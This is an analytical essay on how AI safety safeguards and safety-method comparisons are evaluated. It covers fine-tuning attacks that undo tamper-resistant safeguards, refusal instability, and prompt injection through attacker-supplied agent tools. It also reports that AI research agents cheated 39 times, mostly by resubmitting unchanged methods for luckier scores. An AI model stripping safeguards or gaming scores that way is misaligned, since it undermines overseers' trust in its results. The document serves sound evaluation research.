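*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers had tested two such safeguards. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) suppresses knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, then trains the model against simulated attacks to make that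 knowledge hard to restore. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, tested it against 28 attacks, and reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

To score durability, a tester retrains the protected model as an attacker would and measures how harmful it has become. For RepNoise, a classifier rates the harmfulness of the model's answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1. For TAR, the score is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing gives 25%, so the safeguard has held if a TAR model still scores near 25% after an attack.

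### Changing one part of the test

Qi and colleagues used the inventors' released models throughout, and at first they also kept the inventors' code, data and settings. The original RepNoise test used the same order of training examples every time and always took the model's most likely next word, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first shuffled the examples and ran the test with five random seeds. The published scores lay within the range of these reruns, but at two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard.

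TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but a library it used could turn off the shuffling or override the seed, much like the fault in Li's framework for comparing DPO variants. TAR's inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third restored the score to about 45%. Over five reruns of each attack, the range of scores again included the published score, but the most successful run of each attack passed 60%, compared with 71% for the original model without TAR.

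Attacks also became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one. But the original RepNoise program had mistakenly counted the question and filler tokens in the training loss, while the new one counted only the answer. The new test also sampled the model's answers at random. The result therefore shows that the code made a large difference, but not which part of the code was responsible.

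They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. When they separated the datasets, RepNoise still made no significant difference under the new code.

Small changes to the attack's configuration had a similar effect on TAR. One of the original attacks succeeded only sometimes, but a variant that used almost the same amount of compute restored most of the suppressed knowledge every time. The original tests had not included this variant.

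Changing the prompt format raised TAR's score without any retraining. An early TAR model scored 24.0% in the usual format, which looks like complete ignorance. In another common format, it scored 35.4% under the original scoring rule and over 45% when GPT-4o or people read the answer from the full response. Under the original scoring rule, the same change of format lowered the unprotected model's score from 71.1% to 50.2%, so the safeguard's apparent effect shrank from 47 points to 15.

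TAR's inventors later released a corrected model whose score stays near 25% in every format tested, but it lost abilities it was supposed to keep. It solved 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model, and answered "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. On SORRY-Bench, a general test of refusals, it complied with 32.2% of harmful requests, up from 22.2%.

### The average attack and the best attack

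The published scores for both safeguards were plausible results of a single attack. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A company that retrains a model once for its own purposes wants to know how likely it is to damage the safeguard by accident, and an average over seeds answers that question. A determined attacker can repeat the training and keep the most harmful copy. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

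$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts and a 99% chance in 20. More seeds make the estimate of the average more precise, but they also keep raising the expected result of the best attack.

A handful of seeds can therefore refute a security claim much more easily than support one. If five runs of an attack, each with a different seed, all fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a chance above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a chance above 1% takes 299. These figures apply to only one attack method, and an attacker can switch to another.

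A safeguard that fails in one run out of five may still be useful, because an attacker will need five attempts on average. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make limited claims like this, similar to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Averaging over different attacks can also hide a failure. The main table of TAR results gave the average over 28 attacks. For biological knowledge, 20 were versions of one approach on the same data, and only two used a different kind of training, which largely defeated the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two restore it to 65%. The average is 27.9%, which makes the safeguard look successful. AutoAttack avoids this problem for image classifiers by keeping only the worst result for each image.

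### One response per request

Chance also affects tests that involve no retraining, because a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests got responses with different labels.

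For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of the 20 responses for 92.5% of requests, so a test with one response per request would misclassify 7.5%. The error rate was 1.3% at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely next word, and 9.7% at the highest temperature. These two error rates probably understate the error because they compare one response with the majority of five that include it.

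The judge contributed some of the variation. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to a request at temperature zero, and in nine of those cases the judge labeled the responses inconsistently.

These errors partly cancel in a model's overall refusal rate, but they can still reverse a small gap. If sampling is independent across requests, an error rate of 7.5% gives the refusal rate a standard deviation of at most:

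$$\sqrt{\frac{0.075}{876}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap between two equally unstable models then has a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points. Over all 20 responses, Llama refused 79.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5%. A test with one response per request could rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. With only 100 requests, the standard deviation of the gap could reach 3.9 points, so even a seven-point difference might not be significant.

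The majority label is also a poor standard for a security claim. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time counts as safe on that request, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least partial help. Larsen estimated that, among requests that received full compliance at least once, the median number of tries needed was two.

### When the order of a list changes the verdict

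Test code can have a similar effect on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search programs. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied Agent Security Bench, which offers an agent two harmless tools and one from an attacker. They ran its 400 cases on seven models, using servers that gave identical results when a run was repeated unchanged.

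They then changed only the hash seed, a number that affects how Python arranges unordered collections. Up to 17% of a model's verdicts changed, because the seed determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's list. The overall attack success rate moved by at most five points, since many changes cancelled out. Sorting the list by name made the results repeatable but biased. The attackers' tools all had capitalized names, so they came first, which raised the success rate by up to 19 points compared with the reverse order.

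One defense repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and 1.8 with another. Bounite and Iklassov compared the model with and without the defense under the same eight random tool orders and found a significant average reduction of 4.8 points. They also propose a stricter test for cases where an interested party could have picked the seed or the order. The test adds the share of verdicts that change between two seeds without the defense to the share that change with it, and requires the effect to exceed the sum. The sum here was 25.8 points, so the defense fails this test. It does lower the attack success rate on average, but a chosen order could still reverse that effect.

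The benchmark also counts a crashed run as a failed attack. In four runs, the software serving the models rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Some defenses produce a milder version of the same error by making the agent do less. In 69% of the cases where a warning in the prompt stopped an attack on Mistral Nemo, the agent called no tools.

### Standardized tests from 2026

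Two recent test suites try to make results for tamper-resistant safeguards comparable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) searches for the most damaging version of each attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures the model repeatedly during an attack, because a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

| | Hossain and colleagues | Dahlgren and Muhamed |
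|---|---|---|
| Models | 21 | 11 |
| Attacks | Nine, with 40 trials of each on every model | Four, with fixed settings in the main test |
| Safety score | Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | Error rate on the biology part of WMDP |
| Capability | Attack may cost at most 10% of the model's score on a general test | Average accuracy on three general tests |
| Summary | Worst attack, and average of malicious attacks | Safety multiplied by capability, over the whole attack |

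The limit on lost capability stops the search from selecting attacks that ruin the model. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful under one attack got 18% on the general test, down from 59%, so it might have been little use to an attacker.

With the 10% limit in place, the worst attack still raised harmfulness above 0.74 on every model. TAR reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test, versus 45% for the unprotected model. The limit doesn't penalize this loss because it applies to each model's own starting score. When Dahlgren and Muhamed multiplied safety by capability, TAR came last of their 11 models. Hossain's team also measured refusals, whereas TAR's inventors had mainly claimed to protect against the recovery of weapons knowledge.

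*TamperBench* tuned attacks more than safeguards, partly by design. Each attack had 40 trials, while seven safeguards that the team added to its own code used their inventors' default settings. This suits a security claim, because a developer has to choose a safeguard before release and an attacker can adapt afterwards. It is less suitable for ranking the safeguards, because some defaults may be worse than others. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two of the safeguards against a weakened attack. After tuning, one of them, Booster, cut post-attack harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither safeguard kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models, with or without tuning.

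*TamperTest* reports that a safeguard called latent adversarial training beat an unprotected baseline, with an accuracy of 0.321 against 0.316. The comparison is confounded because the protected model was a version of Llama 3 and the baseline was Llama 3.1. Each accuracy also comes from only 100 questions, with a standard error of up to five percentage points. The lead of 0.005 is therefore no evidence that the safeguard helped.

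### How the safeguards' inventors responded

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, now accepts much of the criticism. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that existing approaches "fail under systematic evaluation", citing the durability study. They retested both safeguards on Llama 3.1 8B at five attack settings. At one setting, the score on the biology part of WMDP reached only 30.7% with TAR and 46.8% with RepNoise. At the other four, scores passed 60% with both safeguards, but the attack took two to three times as many steps with TAR. TAR therefore slowed the attacks more than RepNoise did, which a comparison of final scores would have missed.

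Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping a motivated attacker. They prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing down training, including their own new one. The work this takes is proportional to the model's size. Such safeguards could still reduce accidental misuse.

TAR's inventors have also narrowed their claim, from resisting 5,000 training steps to resisting hundreds. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, inventors across the field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result when outsiders run the attacks is several hundred.

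## Rules for a fair comparison and what to report

A researcher testing one safeguard should tune the attack as hard as possible, but a researcher ranking two methods also has to treat them alike. This can mean using the same settings for both, giving both the same amount of tuning, or running each as its inventors tuned it. These are different experiments, and the choice between them can change which method ranks higher.

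### Three meanings of "fair"

Running both methods with identical settings shows what happens when someone swaps one for the other in a working program. This comparison takes the least work, but the shared settings may suit one method better, as Li's value of $\beta$ suited DPO better than SimPO. In *CRAX*, the clipping range held back the three PPO-based methods but not FOCOPS.

Equal tuning budgets show how well each method performs when someone can run, say, 20 trials. The result holds only for that budget and those search ranges, and "equal" can refer to trials, computing time or money. *CRAX* gave PPO and SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, the same 500 million steps in the simulator. On the arm task, a run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC, so 20 SAC trials use as much computing time as 63 PPO trials. Default settings also complicate the comparison, because they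 often reflect years of earlier tuning that nobody counts.

Running each method with its inventors' tuned settings shows how well the methods perform after expert tuning, which is what someone choosing between two finished systems needs to know. But this comparison can't separate the effect of a better idea from the effect of more tuning. Copying scores from two papers also adds differences in code, seeds and the choice of which point to report. Rerunning the inventors' settings in shared code removes those added differences, though the settings may not suit the new task, as with PPO in Tomar and colleagues' longer runs.

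One search can cover all three meanings. Each method's first trial uses settings shared by all the methods, its second uses the settings its inventors published, and the other 18 use random draws from a declared range. The paper can then report which method wins on the shared settings, on the published settings and after all 20 trials. A change of winner matters because a method that wins only after tuning is a poor choice for someone who can't tune it.

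### A protocol in seven steps

1. Run every method in one codebase, and check that each baseline behaves there as it does in an established program. *CRAX* did this for PPO-Lagrangian on a task with a four-legged robot. Its own version and OmniSafe's both ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost around the limit, but OmniSafe's took about 1.9 million steps to get there and the new one about 1.0 million. The final scores alone would have hidden that difference, some of which may come from the physics software.

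2. Declare the search before seeing any results. Write down which settings the search will vary for each method and over what range, including ordinary ones such as the learning rate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, imposed a similar rule on AI agents that invent and test safety training methods. Each agent had to describe its method and settings in a short paper before training, and a monitoring model rejected the method if the code did something else. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, extend the range and give every method the same number of extra trials.

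3. Give every method the same number of trials and record the computing time they took. Trials from early, informal experiments count too.

4. Choose each method's settings by a rule that covers performance and safety. A simple one takes the highest reward among the settings whose average cost is within the limit. If no setting meets the limit, report the one with the lowest cost and record that the method failed.

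5. Rerun the chosen settings on fresh seeds and publish those scores, not the ones from the search. Keep runs that crash, and decide in advance what score they get.

6. Cross the method with the code. If the new method's program has extras such as reward scaling, train both the new method and the strongest baseline with and without them, as Engstrom and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO.

7. Put an interval on each difference, not only on each average. Suppose two methods average 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero. Name the main comparison in advance as well. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so eight tasks allow 168 comparisons, and about eight of those would look significant at the 5% level even if all seven methods were equal.

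### Choosing settings by two scores

The selection rule in step 4 matters most when a model has an easy way to look safe. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, 12 agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter language model safer on ten measures at once. The submission with the highest combined safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests, so the rules excluded it. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Selecting by the safety score alone would have picked a model that was safer partly because it was less useful.

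A rule must also specify how to treat inconclusive results. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a method because it damaged general ability only if its 95% interval on a test lay entirely below the original model's interval. The tests had 200 or 300 questions, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods scored lower than the original model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

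For safety costs, it makes more sense to count a method as safe only if the upper end of its interval is within the limit. Three seeds are too few for such a strict test, so it belongs at the rerun stage. Even then, Lagrangian methods would often fail it, because they steer the average cost towards the limit. Experimenters can allow for this by training every method towards a slightly lower limit, such as 22 when the real one is 25.

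### What the protocol costs

Suppose a study compares seven methods on eight tasks, tries 20 settings for each with three seeds, and reruns each winner with ten fresh seeds:

$$7 \times 8 \times (20 \times 3 + 10) = 3{,}920 \text{ runs}$$

If every run took 13 minutes, as a PPO run does in *CRAX*, this plan would take about 850 hours, or five weeks, on one H100 graphics processor. It would actually take longer, because some methods are slower and the simulator runs a humanoid at about a third of the speed of simpler robots. *CRAX* measured a top speed of about 20,000 steps per second on Safety-Gymnasium, the older benchmark. At that speed, runs with the same number of steps would take seven hours each, and the whole plan would take about three years on one machine.

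The search uses 3,360 runs and the reruns on fresh seeds use 560, so skipping the reruns reduces the total by only a seventh. A team can save more by giving every setting one seed in the search and only the best five two more. This reduces the total to 2,240 runs, but an unlucky seed could eliminate a good setting. The method-by-code test in step 6 adds two versions, which take 160 runs if both keep the settings already chosen for them. Tuning them again would add another 960.

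Even with ten seeds per method, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more on a single task. A team that can't run that many seeds for every method and task should drop methods or tasks before it drops seeds, because a sound comparison of three methods is more useful than an unreliable ranking of seven.

### Whether AI agents beat human researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that safety methods from AI agents outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems in small open models, such as deception, compliance with jailbreaks and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For seven of the problems, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one. The agents' best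 method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The two sides had very different amounts of search:

| For each problem | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | About 150 | About 4 |
| Feedback between attempts | A score after each one | None |
| Models trained per method | 1 | 3 |
| If a method damaged general ability | Agents could try again | The idea scored zero |
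| Labor cost | Up to $960 | Up to about $5,100 |

The costs come from the paper's rates of $4 an hour for each of five agents, over at most 48 hours, and $150 an hour for researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The humans had the larger budget in dollars, but the agents had about 35 times as many trials. Even if both sides' ideas had been equally good and equally varied, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

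Feedback probably mattered as much as numbers. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and improved the safety score. An agent could see that its method had failed this check and adjust it, but a researcher could not.

The deception problem shows how much refinement can add. The best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism of training the model to give the same honest answers with and without pressure. The human proposal listed its learning rate and other settings as starting values to tune, but the study tested human ideas without letting anyone iterate on them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers 20% (the paper's appendix gives 82% for the agents' method). If the 20% refers to this proposal, two versions of the same basic idea ended more than 60 percentage points apart.

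The paper reports no reruns of the winning methods with fresh seeds for this comparison, and it says the agents' scores are biased upwards because each is the best of many noisy scores. The researchers confirmed 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. Training took about half an hour per method, so ten fresh runs of each of the seven winners would have taken about 35 hours on one processor, compared with about 525 for the search.

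Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. The agents' methods also improved scores on tests the agents never saw, and they still worked when the researchers retrained models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But those checks compared the methods with untrained models, not with the human ideas.

In the one experiment in the paper that did equalize the search, Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, with everything else the same. The two groups performed about equally well, which is consistent with search having produced most of the original gap. It isn't a clean test of human ideas, though, because the agents could abandon the idea after giving it a fair try, and both groups read the same survey of earlier work.

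The study is therefore good evidence that agents with feedback and many attempts find better methods than researchers who get one attempt, but we can learn little from it about whose ideas are better. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison, and the abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot". The summary of an earlier blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that word, so its readers could easily have assumed that the conditions were equal.

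### What existing standards ask for

In 2019, Joelle Pineau and colleagues introduced a reproducibility checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It covers which hyperparameter ranges the authors considered, how they chose among them, how many runs they did and how much the results varied. NeurIPS now has a broader checklist and rejects papers that omit it. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a justification of one or two sentences, according to the instructions included in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email agents.

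The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) uses a similar list of 23 questions. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) describes the list and analyzes the answers from EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences. Two guides cover statistics in more depth. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, by Patterson and colleagues, covers the whole process of running reinforcement learning experiments, including baselines and experimenter bias. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers tests of trained language models. It recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

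A newer approach is to run the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the STAI-X 2026 conference did this with an AI agent. For every table and figure of results, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and how much a rerun's output might differ.

| Standard | Main contents | What a safety comparison also needs |
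|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Training details, error bars, computing resources | Trials for each baseline, dropped runs, violations during training |
| ACL checklist | Hyperparameter search, software versions, whether a score is a single run, average or maximum | Trials for each baseline, the worst run |
| Patterson and colleagues | Runs, tests, tuning, baselines | Rules for a second score such as cost |
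| Miller | Chance in testing a finished model | Training seeds, tuning, attackers who can try many times |
| STAI-X 2026 checklist | Whether the code reproduces each result | Whether the baseline got a fair search |

As the last row shows, reproducible results can still be unfair, because a badly tuned baseline will give the same low score every time anyone runs it.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers. Among papers in the conference's main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or too brief to be useful, and 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves. They also cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Some authors gave the same answer to every question. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental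 Results* (2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce its results. The typical paper documented 20–30% of what was needed.

### A one-page reporting form

The form below is a proposal, not an existing standard. It covers facts that mattered in the cases from safe reinforcement learning, adversarial training and preference training, and it should fit on one page of a paper's appendix.

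| Item | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The exact version of the training and test code for each method | Programs with the same name can score several times higher or lower |
| Changes to baselines | Everything added to or removed from the original program | A baseline can lose because it lacks an extra that the new method has |
| Trials per method | Settings tried, their ranges and the computing time, including early experiments | The best of many trials wins even between identical methods |
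| Seeds run and dropped | Every seed started, and why any is missing from the results | Leaving out failed runs hides the outcomes that matter most for safety |
| Smoothing | The length of every averaging window, including those built into the library | A long window can keep a severe violation below the limit |
| Reported point | Last, best or averaged, and whether from training or separate tests | The winner can depend on when the score was taken |
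| Worst run | The lowest reward and highest cost of any seed | An average can hide one dangerous run among several safe ones |
| Cost limit | The limit in training and in testing, how the authors chose it, and any others they tried | Some methods win only at certain limits |

Even careful studies can leave such items unclear. The main text of *CRAX* says its scores come from test episodes run with the final policy, but an appendix says they come from training episodes. A line on the form for the source of the scores would require a single answer. That answer might also explain why scores on the arm task were lower in the settings sweeps than in the main comparison.

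For language models, the cost limit corresponds to the loss of helpfulness or general ability that the study allows, and the worst run to the most harmful model that any seed or attack produced.

### When a model is too expensive to train twice

Some models are too expensive to train ten times. With one run per method, a paper can still report that one trained model beat another. To claim that one method is better, researchers also need to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation from other runs, usually of smaller models. The gap between the two runs is significant only if it exceeds about 2.8 times that standard deviation. The estimate is rough because small models can be more fragile than large ones, as Huang and colleagues found with PPO.

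Teams can often repeat only the stage they are comparing. For example, they can start several preference-training runs from the same pretrained model, which takes far less compute than repeating all of the training. This captures variation from the stage where the methods differ, but not from earlier stages.

If even that is too expensive, the paper should present its ranking as tentative. Chen and colleagues did this when they removed parts of their agents' working environment and ran each version once. Without a shared forum for results, the agents' best score on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Their paper calls the drop only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same version differed more than the versions did.

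### Whether equal budgets favor simple methods

Equal tuning budgets favor methods with fewer settings, sometimes heavily. Suppose a third of each setting's range works well, and a trial succeeds only if every setting falls in its good third. A random trial then succeeds one time in nine for a method with two settings and one time in 243 for a method with five. After 20 trials, the method with two settings has a 91% chance of at least one success, while the method with five has an 8% chance.

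Part of this advantage is legitimate, because users with little time for tuning are also less likely to find good settings for a complex method. The protocol also limits the advantage by including the inventors' published settings among the trials, so a complex method with good defaults doesn't depend on luck in the search. A plot of the expected best score against the number of trials, as Dodge and colleagues proposed, shows whether the complex method was still improving when the tuning budget ran out. If it was, the paper should say that the ranking may change with more tuning.

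Unequal search can also mislead in the other direction, by making complexity look useful. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents proposed more complex methods as each search went on, and the later methods scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

### Keeping a form from becoming a ritual

The EMNLP figures support the objection that authors fill in checklists without much thought. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* adds that the NeurIPS checklist verifies "intention, not execution", and that someone who invented their results could complete any such list. The proposed form requires numbers and file versions instead of "yes" or "no", which makes careless answers easier to spot, but authors can still answer dishonestly.

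Checking the answers against the code works better. At STAI-X 2026, the agent examined 133 tables and figures from 36 papers and reproduced 48. Most of the other 85 had acceptable explanations, such as restricted data or experiments too long to rerun. The agent asked for a correction or clarification on only 17 of them, and on three results it had reproduced. After human review, Dong and colleagues raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The authors' replies and revisions settled all 20, although some results remained only partly verified. The conference would not publish a paper with an open issue, which gave authors a good reason to respond.

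That was a small conference, and auditors make mistakes too. Dong and colleagues describe a project at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, whose organizers claimed a paper was wrong, then had to withdraw the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In a test of an AI assistant that checks NeurIPS checklists, rewording the authors' explanations improved its verdicts even though the papers hadn't changed. An auditor should therefore rely on code and records more than on what authors write about them.

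Tuning is the hardest item to audit. Rerunning the final code can confirm a baseline's score but can't show how many settings the researchers tried or how many seeds they dropped. An auditor needs the logs of every run, including failed ones. Training programs usually save these logs, so a conference could require researchers to submit them with the form.
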